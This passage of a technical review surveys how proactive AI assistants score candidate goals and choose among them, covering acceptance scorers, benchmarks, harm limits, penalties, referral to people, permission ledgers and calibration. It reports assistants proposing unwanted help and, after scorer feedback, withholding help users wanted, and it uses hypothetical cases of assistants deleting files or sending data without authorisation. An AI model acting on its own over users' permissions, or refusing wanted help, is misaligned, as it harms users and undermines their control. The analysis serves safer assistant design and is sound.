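| False detection | No | Proposed a task anyway | Reject | 0% | 100% |

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's acceptances that people agreed with) and recall (the share of people's acceptances that the model matched). The trained scorer reached 91.80% and GPT-4o 67.04%. GPT-4o's score is close to complete failure, because a program that accepted every entry would have scored 66.67%. GPT-4o's recall was 100% and its precision 50.42%. The percentages fit a test with 120 entries, 30 of each type, of which GPT-4o accepted 119.

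Training raised the LLaMA model's agreement with human judgments from 55.00% of entries to 91.67%. The annotators agreed with one another at roughly the same rate on the test set, so there was little room for further improvement. All ten of the scorer's mistakes were on entries where the assistant stayed silent. It accepted silence in six cases where the user needed help and rejected it in four where the user didn't. It judged all 60 proposed tasks correctly.

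That perfect record doesn't show that the scorer can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The test's 120 entries comprise 30 of each of the four types, and none of these covers the important case in which the user needs help and the assistant proposes the wrong thing. In all four, the correct verdict depends only on whether the user needed help and whether the assistant spoke, so a scorer could get full marks by working out whether the user needed help, without reading the proposed task. For example, when John writes to suggest a meeting, the user does need help, but the test doesn't show whether the scorer would approve offering John a slot and reject sending his team the draft figures.

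The test also had only 60 entries, so a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The test entries came from the same generators and labelling exercise as the training entries, and the random split probably put near-copies in both sets. Even with these limits, the result shows that 1,640 human judgements can train a small model to predict when people want to be left alone, which much larger models of the time could not do without such training.

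### Using the scorer to grade and advise

Lu and colleagues ran eight assistants on 233 events recorded from real computer use and used the scorer to predict whether the user would have accepted each proposal. Their fine-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest F1, at 66.47%, ahead of GPT-4o at 64.60%. The ranking could easily change with human graders, because that lead is under two points and the scorer's judgments had differed from people's on about 8% of entries. The broader finding that all the assistants offered too much help is probably safer, since it doesn't rest on small differences. Even for the fine-tuned assistants, about half of the proposals were false alarms.

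The researchers also tested the scorer as an adviser, which is closer to how an assistant would use one. The assistant drafted a proposal, received the scorer's feedback and then revised it. GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 51.85% to 44.74% of its proposals, but its recall fell from 98.11% to 56.76% because assistants tended to stop making proposals after receiving feedback. Its F1 score fell from 64.60% to 56.00%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 52.15% to 59.22%, because it had been making so many bad proposals that making none was often better.

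In another version, the assistant could offer up to three tasks at once, and the offer counted as a success if the scorer accepted any of them. Every assistant did better this way, as expected with more chances to succeed. Adding the scorer's advice made almost no difference to GPT-4o (77.72% before, 77.53% after) or GPT-4o-mini (78.80% before, 79.05% after), but it raised the untrained LLaMA model from 69.10% to 74.76%.

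The advice produced weak results, given that the same model also graded the assistants. An assistant that followed the advice perfectly should have scored very well. For a desirability scorer, the assistants' shift toward silence is a drawback because users miss help they wanted. With a safety scorer, however, most users would be content if it gave a low score to deleting the duplicate files and the assistant then did nothing.

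### Simulated users as judges

Two benchmarks from 2026 evaluate proposed tasks without a trained scorer. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that the simulated events in Lu and colleagues' work are only text, so nobody can check what happens after a user accepts a proposal. They built a simulated phone with working apps, such as email, calendar, messaging and shopping, and a set of 143 scenarios called Pare-Bench. One language model plays the user and moves through the apps screen by screen. Another plays the assistant, which can read everything directly but can't change anything until the user accepts a proposal. A program then checks whether the phone ended up in the right state.

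The simulated user that judges proposals here is an ordinary language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, instructed to be strict and to reject proposals that are vague or misread the situation. Unlike the annotators of recorded activity, it has a definite goal to judge proposals against. For example, a scenario might start by giving it an email about meeting Alice and the goal of putting the meeting in the calendar. The assistant has to infer this goal.

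An assistant's proposals can be accepted much more often than they are carried out successfully. The simulated user accepted 78.2% of proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and the user's goal was achieved in 42.0% of runs. For Qwen 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, the rates were 63.7% and 18.5%. The smaller model guessed what the user wanted fairly well but was bad at doing it. A scorer that sees only the goal would rate the two assistants' proposals much more similarly than their success rates warrant. Results also varied between attempts. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of scenarios, but all four times on only 18.2%.

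Nathani and colleagues also tested 50 of the scenarios with different models playing the user. The table shows the share of each assistant's proposals that each simulated user accepted.

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
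| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% |

The assistants' ranking by success changes with the model that plays the user, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the order stays the same. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude beat Gemini 3 Flash by 45.5% to 35.0%, but with Qwen as the user, Gemini won by 44.5% to 36.5%. In the ranking by acceptance, only the bottom two assistants swap places, and by less than the margin of error.

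The acceptance rates matter more for a goal scorer than their order does. One simulated user was twice as likely as another to accept GPT-5's proposals. Some of this gap may arise because each user gave the assistant different actions to react to, but much of it looks like a difference in strictness. No human took part, so nobody knows which simulated user is closest to a real one. A developer who replaced human labels with a prompted judge would unintentionally set the scorer's threshold by choosing that judge. Nathani and colleagues suggest using acceptance and success as rewards for training assistants, in which case the choice of judge would also influence what the assistants learn to propose.

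The benchmark's most useful idea may be that the simulated user can seek more information before accepting or rejecting a proposal. The user sees only the start of an incoming email, as on a real phone, while the assistant sees all of it. When the assistant proposes something immediately, the user sometimes ignores the proposal and opens the email first. This happened with 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Most of these cases never reached a decision because the simulation stopped after ten turns. An accept-or-reject scorer has to treat such a proposal as good or bad, even though the user hasn't read enough to judge it. If asked whether to send John's team the draft figures, a careful colleague would probably say "let me look at them first", and a goal-scoring project could offer its annotators that option.

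### Records of what people asked for

The other benchmark, *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses over 500 hours of recorded computer use instead of a judge or scorer. The recordings come from volunteers, mostly students, with a screenshot taken every second. Of the 28,528 events, 7,222 involved an AI assistant such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and the benchmark counts these as the moments when a person needed help. A model is given the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the person is about to turn to an AI assistant and, if so, what they will ask.

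Without training for the task, language models were bad at predicting when people would ask for help and what they would ask for. The best at timing, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. GPT-4o-mini caught 96.2% of the moments when people asked for help, but only 52.7% of the moments it picked were real requests. Lu and colleagues also found that models predicted requests too often. The team made the test hard on purpose by choosing moments without a request that closely resembled those with one. No model that relied on prompting alone named the right category of request more than 38.2% of the time.

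Asking the models to reason first had mixed effects. One small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 51.7% to 41.0% on timing. Tang and colleagues observe that models that reason at length tend to predict problems the user might have later and miss what the user needs now. Lu and colleagues' acceptance model also generates reasoning before its judgment. Training may have corrected this tendency, but we can't tell from their test whether the reasoning helped.

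When the models had access to a structured record of the user's past habits, their average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.1% on timing and from 31.2% to 39.6% on the category of request. For example, whether a user welcomes a reminder about an unpaid invoice depends a good deal on whether they normally chase clients or leave it to an accountant. A goal scorer with the same weights for everyone lacks this information unless its developers put it into the context.

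The benchmark's clearest lesson concerns training data. The team trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base model that Lu and colleagues used, on 741 real examples, and its accuracy on timing rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of synthetic examples took it only to 62.1%. Part of the reason may be that simulated people ask for help too regularly. The team measured this with a burstiness score,

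B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between one request and the next and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. A perfectly regular sequence scores −1, a random one about 0, and one with clusters of requests between long silences approaches 1. Real people scored 0.787. When a language model decided at the same moments whether to ask for help, it scored 0.166. A scorer that learned from simulated users could therefore misjudge when a real person wants to be left alone, even if it had a good sense of which tasks are useful.

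Using people's behaviour as the label avoids asking them to imagine what they would have accepted, but behaviour isn't the same as approval. The benchmark counts help as a false alarm if the user would have welcomed it but never thought to request it, even though a proactive assistant is meant to provide that kind of help. It also counts a user's request as the correct prediction even when the request is unwise.

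Both benchmarks barely cover the tasks where a bad proposal would do the most damage. Tang and colleagues filtered out sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, during recording and let participants delete any screenshot without giving a reason. They acknowledge that this may bias the data towards less sensitive work. Nathani and colleagues leave a banking app to future work, noting that a mistaken intervention there would do far more harm. An assistant could therefore score very well on either benchmark without being tested on its judgement about money or medical records.

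### Learning from goals that people invented

A scorer can also learn from the goals that people set for themselves, without anyone judging proposals. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game to play in it, with scoring rules. They ended up with 98 games, many of which involved throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks. The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program that calculates a player's score from a recording of their play, so each game is a goal in the formal sense given earlier, a description with a measure of progress.

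Their scorer, which they call a fitness function, estimates how much a game resembles one a person would make. It is a weighted sum, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) lists 89 features of the game g, each between 0 and 1, and θ holds the learned weights. Some features describe the program's structure, such as its length or whether any of its conditions are redundant. Others measure whether the game's parts refer to one another. Two are based on whether anyone in 382 recordings of people in the room did what the game requires, which roughly indicates whether it is possible.

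The training needed no annotators. The researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of every game by deleting a random piece of its program and growing a random replacement, which gave 100,352 damaged games in all. They then adjusted the weights so that each real game scored above a set of damaged ones, using the loss

loss = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻) ) ]

where g⁺ is the real game and the sum runs over the damaged games g⁻. With a single damaged game this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, with the human-made game as the preferred option. The team also kept looking for damaged games that scored too well and added features that would catch them.

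A search program then used the scorer to write new games. It divided possible games into 2,000 kinds, based on features such as the number of ball-throwing or block-stacking rules, and kept the highest-scoring game it found of each kind. Half of these 2,000 games scored higher than the median human game.

To test the scores, Davidson and colleagues had 100 other people rate a sample of games without knowing who or what had made them. Some were human games, and others were "matched" games, which the program had written but were of the same kinds as the human ones. These two groups got similar ratings on all seven scales, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. The remaining games were "unmatched", meaning that the program had written them and they were of kinds no person had invented. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, for no apparent reason.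 Raters found the unmatched games harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than the human games.

The unmatched games still did worse on several scales after the analysis accounted for their fitness scores, so a given score was a weaker sign of quality for an unfamiliar kind of game than for a familiar one. The 98 human games covered only 47 of the 2,000 kinds, so the scorer was extrapolating almost everywhere. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and the cases it is used on. The evidence is limited because raters agreed rather poorly with one another and the 30 unmatched games were a tiny sample of the 1,953 kinds without a human example. In the scorer's favour, a version trained on 78 of the human games worked about as well as the full one, including on the kinds of game that the other 20 represented.

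Raters found higher-scoring games easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, but also less creative, less difficult and less helpful for learning about the room. The researchers suspect that the scorer gives its highest scores to the most typical games. A scorer trained the same way on office workers' to-do lists would probably give high scores to common items such as meeting invitations, and lower scores to suggestions that were valuable because nobody had thought of them.

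A low typicality score is some reason to suspect a goal, but this method doesn't train the scorer to detect sensible goals that people would object to. Its negative examples were damaged games, all of them incoherent or impossible. "Send the client list to a competitor" is short, feasible and coherent, and it differs by one word from things people do every day. To learn to recognise such goals, the scorer would need objectionable goals among its negative examples, and someone would have to decide which goals are objectionable.

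The design is much easier to inspect than a neural scorer with 8 billion parameters. A developer can look up how much each of the 89 features contributed to a game's score, or remove a feature to see what happens. When the researchers removed the two features that check whether a game is possible, the model's output became markedly worse.

### A robot that can afford bad advice

Most of these scorers cause harm, or at least annoyance, when they are wrong. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents HuGE, a method designed so that a scorer's mistakes would only cause delays. HuGE is for robots that have to reach a distant goal set by a person, such as a kitchen with the microwave and two cabinets open. A robot that acts at random will almost never reach such a goal, so it needs intermediate goals.

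People guide the robot by comparing pictures of two situations it has already reached and clicking the one closer to the final goal. A neural network called the goal selector learns from these clicks, again with the Bradley-Terry model, to estimate how far any situation is from the goal. The robot then randomly picks a situation it has reached before, favoring those that seem closer to the goal, returns to it and tries random actions from there. Some of these actions lead to new situations, and the cycle repeats.

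HuGE teaches the robot how to move through hindsight, without using the selector's estimates. Wherever the robot ends up, the actions it took are a correct example of how to get there, even if it was aiming for somewhere else, and the robot learns to imitate them. A mistaken click can therefore send the robot to explore the wrong corner, but it can't teach the robot that this corner is the goal. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the agent maximises the learned reward itself, so it also learns from the errors in that reward.

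Ordinary people's comparisons were good enough to train HuGE's goal scorer. For the kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons, and most took less than two minutes to make the recommended 30. The simulated robot learned better from these than from labels from a simple program. On six simulated tasks, HuGE also did better than training on a reward learned from human preferences. A physical robot, starting from five imperfect demonstrations, learned to draw the letter U in about six hours with 150 comparisons.

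Torne and colleagues argue that wrong feedback slows learning but doesn't change the end result. When they tested this by adding increasing amounts of noise to the labels, the robot needed more steps but still learned the task. The tests were run in simulation and a program supplied the labels, so they are better evidence about scattered mistakes than about a misconception that many people share.

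How much a consistent error in the selector's distance estimates could matter depends on how much the robot trusts them. When choosing where to explore, the robot picks a situation with probability proportional to exp(−α × distance), where distance is the selector's estimate of how far the situation is from the goal and α sets how much the robot trusts that estimate. Suppose the selector wrongly puts a useful situation two units further from the goal than a useless one. With α = 1, the robot picks the useful one 12% of the time when choosing between the two, and loses little. With α = 5, it picks the useful one about once in 22,000 times. In theory the robot would still reach the goal eventually, but it might take too long to be practical.

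Slow learning is a minor drawback only if the robot's detours do no harm, as in a simulator. In the drawing task, every wrong stroke stayed on the board and spoiled the rest of the attempt, so the team had to make the robot explore in very small steps, and a script wiped the board between attempts. An office assistant that explored by deleting files or emailing clients would have no script to undo its actions. HuGE can work with a poor selector because a person chose the final goal and the robot can start again after a bad attempt. When an assistant chooses its own goals and acts on them in a real office, a scorer's mistake may be impossible to undo.

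## How do scores decide which goal is pursued first?

A system needs a decision rule to turn scores into a choice. The same scores can lead to different choices under different rules. Each rule also works only if the scores have certain properties, which the training methods described so far don't always produce.

Suppose the office assistant has five candidate goals. For each, it has estimates of the benefit b if the goal succeeds, the probability p that it succeeds, and the probability h that pursuing it does serious harm. The numbers are invented.

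| Option | b | p | h | b × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the drive | 4 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 3.80 |
| Delete duplicate files | 6.5 | 0.90 | 0.040 | 5.85 |
| Renegotiate a contract by email | 9 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 4.50 |
| Draft a report for review | 7 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 5.60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | – | – | 0 |

### Ranking, and multiplying by the chance of success

The simplest rule ranks the options by benefit and takes the top one, which here is the contract. Only the order of the scores has to be right, and a scorer trained only on comparisons can provide that. The options have to include doing nothing, because the rule always picks one of them.

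Ranking by benefit also doesn't account for the renegotiation failing half the time. Ranking by expected benefit, b × p (benefit times the chance of success), puts deletion first at 5.85.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a well-known version of this rule for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A person gives an instruction such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and the robot has a set of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. For each skill, a language model estimates the probability that the skill is the right next step. A second model, trained by trial and error, estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. This repeats until the top choice is "done".

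On 101 instructions, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, compared with 67% when the language model's probability was the only score. The gap was widest, at 64% against 18%, on instructions that tested whether the robot took account of its current situation. In these tests, a person had already chosen the goal, and SayCan chose the steps towards it. The usefulness score was the likelihood of a piece of text, and didn't include a human judgement of whether the step was desirable or an estimate of harm.

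Ahn and colleagues state that the product assumes a failed skill makes no progress. That is reasonable for a robot that misses a sponge, but a failed renegotiation can annoy the client, which is worse than no progress. If failure has a value of −3 instead of 0, the contract's expected value drops from 4.5 to 3.0.

Multiplication also requires a benefit scale with a true zero. Subtracting 3 from every benefit in the table leaves the ranking by b unchanged, but the report's product now exceeds deletion's, 3.20 to 3.15. A scorer trained only on comparisons could have produced either set of numbers. If a developer multiplies its scores by a chance of success, the top-ranked goal therefore depends partly on where training happened to set the zero.

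### A limit on harm or a price for it

None of these calculations uses h. A system can include it by discarding every option whose h is above a limit, then ranking the rest. With a limit of 0.01, deletion and the contract are excluded, and the report ranks highest by b × p. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on proactive AI, uses the same order. A policy fixes which behaviours are permitted, and the agent picks the most valuable of them, which can be restraint.

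The other way is to put a price on harm and subtract it, scoring each option as

b × p − w × h

where w is the number of units of benefit that a serious harm would cancel out. With a low w, deletion still wins. The choice moves to the report at a weight of about 6.6, where the extra risk of deletion (0.038) cancels its extra expected benefit (0.25). At that weight, a serious harm counts for slightly less than one successfully drafted report, so anyone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer the report.

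The report then ranks first until w reaches 1,800, when the backup replaces it. Above 3,800, the assistant does nothing. A developer who can't decide whether a serious harm is worth 50 units or 1,000 gets the same first choice either way. With other sets of options, the choice may depend more on that value.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which objections multiply the score instead of reducing it by a fixed amount:

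score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Gᵢ(a) × Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ(a))

Here i runs over the agent's standing aims, such as keeping the office tidy, and wᵢ is each aim's weight. Gᵢ combines the considerations in favour of option a under that aim, and each Dᵢₖ is an objection. G is a geometric mean, so that one strong consideration can't hide a weak one. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If objections run from 0 to 1, an objection of 0.1 has little effect, while one of 0.9 removes nine tenths of the term it applies to.

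An objection reduces only the term for its own aim, so it is weaker than the "veto-like force" the paper describes. Suppose tidiness and data safety each have a weight of 0.5, and deletion has a G of 0.9 for tidiness. Even if a total objection reduces the data-safety term to zero, deletion still scores 0.45, which beats a harmless option with a G of 0.4 for both aims. To get a real veto, a developer would have to enter the objection under every aim.

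### Choosing the threshold

A limit of 0.01 sounds prudent but is arbitrary. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, calculate a threshold from costs instead, for the decision whether an assistant should offer help at all. Their system estimates the probability q that the user needs help and the probability a that the user would accept an offer. It makes the offer only if

a ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + q × C_FN)

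where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of missing a chance to help. If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, the assistant speaks up when acceptance is at least 50% likely. If the chance that the user needs help is only 10%, acceptance has to be at least 91% likely. The formula can be rearranged as q × a × C_FN ≥ (1 − a) × C_FA, which weighs the expected gain from offering help against the expected cost of a false alarm. This threshold is therefore a price in another form.

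Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use the rule and tested it on Lu and colleagues' 233 recorded events. It reached an F1 of 86.61%, against 66.47% for the best assistant in Lu and colleagues' comparison. Part of that gap may come from a change of judge, because a vote among three large language models judged the new model, while the older assistants' figures exactly match those Lu and colleagues obtained with their trained scorer. The new model's lead over DeepSeek-R1, its larger teacher model, is more reliable evidence. It scored 86.61% to DeepSeek-R1's 83.28% with the automatic judges, and 84.85% to 82.05% with human experts.

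The formula did badly when the researchers tested thresholds without the rest of the method. A fixed threshold of 0.5 reached an F1 of 80.74%, compared with 70.29% for the full formula and 46.83% for a version based on the two costs alone. They attribute this to poor estimates of need, but that can't explain the worst result, because the costs-only version doesn't use those estimates. It caught only 38.54% of the cases where help was welcome, so its threshold was probably too high for the acceptance probabilities that the model produced. A formula derived from costs needs accurate probabilities, which the next section examines.

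For offers of help, the exact threshold may not matter much. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reports that using the test answers to pick the best threshold for each run raised average F1 by at most 1.5 points over a fixed 0.5. A threshold chosen on four language models and applied to a fifth lost 0.4 points on average. But a slightly wrong limit on h can let the deletion through, while a slightly wrong threshold for offers leads to a few annoying offers at worst.

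### Choosing at random

A system can also draw its goal at random, with better scores more likely to win. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a taxonomy of what AI agents do, distinguishes *argmax*, which takes the highest score, from *softmax*, which samples. Under softmax, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where s is the score and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With b × p as the score and T = 1, the assistant picks deletion 46% of the time, the report 36%, the contract 12% and the backup 6%. More than half of its choices are therefore options that the limit on h would have excluded. If it applies the limit first and samples from what remains, it picks the report 86% of the time and the backup 14%.

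Softmax requires scores with a meaningful scale but not a true zero, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Doubling every score, however, raises deletion's share from 46% to 59% and cuts the contract's to 4%. With two options, Bradley-Terry scores and T = 1, softmax picks each option exactly as often as the model predicts people would. Eight of the ten annotators in the earlier example approved of sending John's team the draft figures, so an assistant choosing between that and doing nothing would send the figures four times out of five. Few people would want their own disagreement about a confidential document settled at random.

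Choosing among options with some randomness helps a developer learn how a different rule would have performed. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, explains how to estimate this from old records. Each recorded result is weighted by the probability of that choice under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. If the old rule always took the top-scoring option, the records contain no results for the options it passed over, and weighting can't fill that gap. The developer can limit the random choice to options that have passed the safety limit.

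### Handing the choice to a person

When the scorer is unsure, the system can refer the choice to a person, but a developer first has to define "unsure". *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition with a statistical guarantee. In its example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

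In their method, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives its confidence in each of the five. To decide how much confidence is enough, the researchers use 400 practice scenarios with known right answers and look up how much confidence the model had in each right answer. Suppose they want the robot to succeed in 90% of cases, and the right answer got a confidence of at least 0.25 in about 90% of the practice scenarios. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. If exactly one is left, it carries out that option. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

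With this rule, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set it keeps, which should happen at most 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the robot then keeps more options and asks more questions. In the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the practice ones and that the person answers correctly. The first assumption is harder to satisfy when a robot takes several steps, because each action changes what it encounters next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by practising on whole sequences and using the lowest confidence in each. The assumption is even harder to satisfy for an assistant that proposes its own goals, because updating the generator changes the proposals.

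The guarantee is also an average over all situations. An office assistant could meet a 90% target by getting every meeting invitation right and most deletions wrong, if deletions were rare enough. KnowNo refers a choice when several options look plausible, whether or not any of them is dangerous. If the model were confident that the metal bowl was the right one, the robot would put it in the microwave without asking. Referral therefore works best when combined with a limit on harm.

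### Permission and the value of waiting

*Proactive Service Agents* also combines several of these rules in one framework. At each moment the assistant can stay silent, ask for information or permission, assist, or act. Assisting means offering something the user can turn down, such as a suggestion or a draft, while acting means changing something outside the conversation.

Before comparing values, the assistant narrows its options to an *admissible set*. An option a is admissible only if the user has permitted it and

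P(L(a) > H) ≤ ε

where L(a) is the loss that the option might cause, H is the level above which a loss is unacceptable, and ε is the largest tolerable probability of exceeding it. With ε at 0.01, this is the same limit on h as before.

A *permission ledger* records what the user has authorised, for which purpose and until when. It changes only when the user verifiably grants permission, alters its scope or withdraws it. Predicted approval can't replace an entry. If the scorer predicts a 99% chance that the user would agree to the deletion, the assistant has a good reason to ask but no authority to delete. If permission were only another term in a weighted sum, a large enough benefit could always outweigh its absence. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, measure success by predicted acceptance.

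The assistant then compares the best admissible option with silence:

Δ = max Q(a) − Q(silent)

The maximum covers every admissible option except silence, and the assistant intervenes only if Δ is positive. Q(a) is the value of taking option a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, minus a penalty for interruptions, questions and lost privacy. The value of silence therefore includes the chance to act later. If a drive backup would slow the user's computer now, it might be worth 2.8 now and 3.7 at lunchtime. Δ is then −0.9, so the assistant waits, although a simple ranking would put the backup above doing nothing.

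People seem to care about such delays. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presented 30 participants with imagined scenarios. The participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it if the assistant did the work while they were away, even when the result needed correcting.

A question has value if the answer might change what the assistant does next. Suppose the user has permitted both the deletion and the report, but deletion's h of 0.04 puts it over the limit. The assistant could ask whether the folder holds anybody's only copy of a file. Assume for simplicity that the answer settles whether the deletion is safe. With probability 0.96 it is safe, and the assistant gets 5.85 instead of the report's 5.60. With probability 0.04 the assistant falls back on the report. The average is 5.84, so the question is worth 0.24, which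 is not enough to justify even a small interruption. If the assistant had already drafted the report, the next best option would be the backup at 3.80, and the same question would be worth about 1.97. The value of asking therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on how uncertain the scorer is.

When users tire of questions, the assistant can end up acting without asking. In a simple case of the framework, each option's value is linear in q, the probability that the user needs help. Suppose silence is worth 0, asking −1 + 3q and acting −6 + 10q. The assistant should stay silent while q is below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.71, and act above that. If the user grows tired of questions and the value of asking falls to −2.5 + 3q, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should switch from silence to acting at q = 0.6. A developer who adds confirmation prompts everywhere may therefore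 tire users so much that, by the assistant's own calculation, it should ask less often about the cases that matter. The permission ledger limits the damage because no calculation of value can override it.

An option that fails the test in one form may pass in another. Sending the renegotiation email has an h of 0.03 and is inadmissible, but drafting it for the user to read is probably fine. Tang, Cao and colleagues recommend that an assistant switch from acting to assisting or asking when risk is high or confidence is low. In the study by Oh and colleagues, trust fell sharply after the assistant once misjudged how much to do by itself, even though the task came out right, and later good behaviour didn't always restore it.

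The framework is for analysing assistants, and the survey doesn't test any system built on it. Calculating Q exactly would require a model of how everything the assistant does affects the user's needs, attention and trust. According to the survey, none of the 13 datasets and studies in its main comparison follows individual users over the long term, so nobody knows yet whether assistants that pass such a gate leave people better off.

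The survey's limit on severe risk also applies to one action at a time. The survey sets cumulative budgets for interruptions, questions and privacy, but not for severe harm. If an assistant pursues a hundred goals, each with an independent 0.008 chance of severe harm (h), every goal passes the limit of 0.01, but the chance of at least one severe harm is about 55%. A developer could add up h over a week and stop the assistant when the total gets too high.

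### An agent that weighs its own values

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum to choose goals for a simulated household agent that receives no instructions. Its system, ValuePlanner, gives the agent seven values, including physical security, pleasure, achievement and care for its surroundings. The agent's "persona" is a list of weights, one for each value, and the agent tries to maximise the weighted total of its gains. An agent with a high weight on pleasure spends its time on leisure, while one that gives the most weight to care for its surroundings cleans.

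A generator proposes a sequence of goals. A critic then assesses how well the sequence serves the weighted values and whether another would do better, and the generator revises it. A conventional planning program looks for a series of actions that would achieve each goal. If it finds none within 15 seconds, the system treats the goal as unreachable, even though a longer search might have found one. The weighted sum covers everything the agent cares about, and feasibility is a separate pass-or-fail test.

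Without the critic, the generator's plans earned an average value of 12.42, about the same as the best competing method's 11.91. Two rounds of criticism raised the average to 14.61, and four rounds raised it to 17.08. However, there were only ten scenarios, and the standard deviation after four rounds was around 7.

However, the critic is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with written instructions, not a learned goal scorer in the sense used here. The generator is the same model with different instructions, so the two are likely to share blind spots. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, gave the final scores, also from written instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained neither model on human judgements of candidate goals.

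Thirteen participants compared pairs of the agents' days, and their preferences correlated strongly with the model's final scores. In a second test, people who watched an agent's behaviour guessed its priorities better than chance. Both tests measured whether behaviour fits a given set of values, not whether anyone would want an agent with those values in their house. Safety at home is one of the seven values, so an agent that gives it a low weight will give up safety for pleasure, and no limit on harm prevents this.

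### When a limit works better than a price

The choice between a limit on harm and a weighted penalty for it depends largely on which estimates are likely to be wrong. Suppose the scorer mistakenly puts the contract's benefit at 90 instead of 9. With a penalty weight of w = 100, the contract scores 42 and beats the report, which scores 5.4. A limit of 0.01 still excludes the contract, because its h of 0.03 is over the limit regardless of benefit. A limit is therefore better when estimates of benefit are unreliable, or when a persuasive generator can inflate them. It also doesn't require people to agree on how much benefit would justify a privacy breach.

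A penalty on h works better than a limit when the scorer makes moderate errors in h. If the scorer puts deletion's h at 0.008 instead of 0.04, deletion passes the limit, h no longer affects the choice, and deletion wins with 5.85. With a penalty of 100 per unit of h, deletion scores 5.05 and the report still wins with 5.40. Any penalty above about 42 would give the same result. A limit also treats an h of 0.0099 very differently from one of 0.0101, so it would rule out an action that could save the company if its risk was slightly too high. When every option is over the limit, including doing nothing, the limit gives no guidance, but a penalty still picks out the least bad option.

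Using both a limit and a penalty protects against either of these errors. The assistant first discards everything with an h above 0.01, then ranks what remains by b × p − 100h. The limit removes the overrated contract, and the penalty keeps the report ahead of the deletion when h is 0.008. This takes no extra computation, but someone has to choose two numbers instead of one.

If the scorer had set h for deletion at 0.001, either rule would choose deletion, alone or combined with the other. Raising the penalty on h wouldn't help, because deletion would look safer than the report. Referral might not help either, since a scorer can be confident and wrong. The permission ledger would stop the deletion if the user had never authorised it, because that check doesn't depend on the scorer's estimates.

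## Can a score be read as the probability that a goal is acceptable?

A limit of 0.01 on the chance of serious harm works as intended only if about one in a hundred of the goals that a scorer puts at 0.01 does serious harm. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a scorer is calibrated for acceptance, people accept 70% of the goals it gives a 70% chance. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, even on ordinary goals that weren't selected for their high scores, and most corrections work only while new goals resemble the old ones.

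To measure calibration, developers sort held-out goals into bins by predicted probability, then compare each bin's average prediction with the share of its goals that people accepted. Here is an invented example with 1,000 goals.

| Average prediction | Goals in the bin | Share accepted | Gap | Gap × share of all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
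| 0.35 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

A *reliability curve* plots the share accepted against the average prediction. For a calibrated scorer the curve follows the diagonal. In this example it is flatter, because the scorer's predictions are too close to certainty at both ends, which makes it overconfident. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) adds up the last column:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accepted_b − predicted_b|

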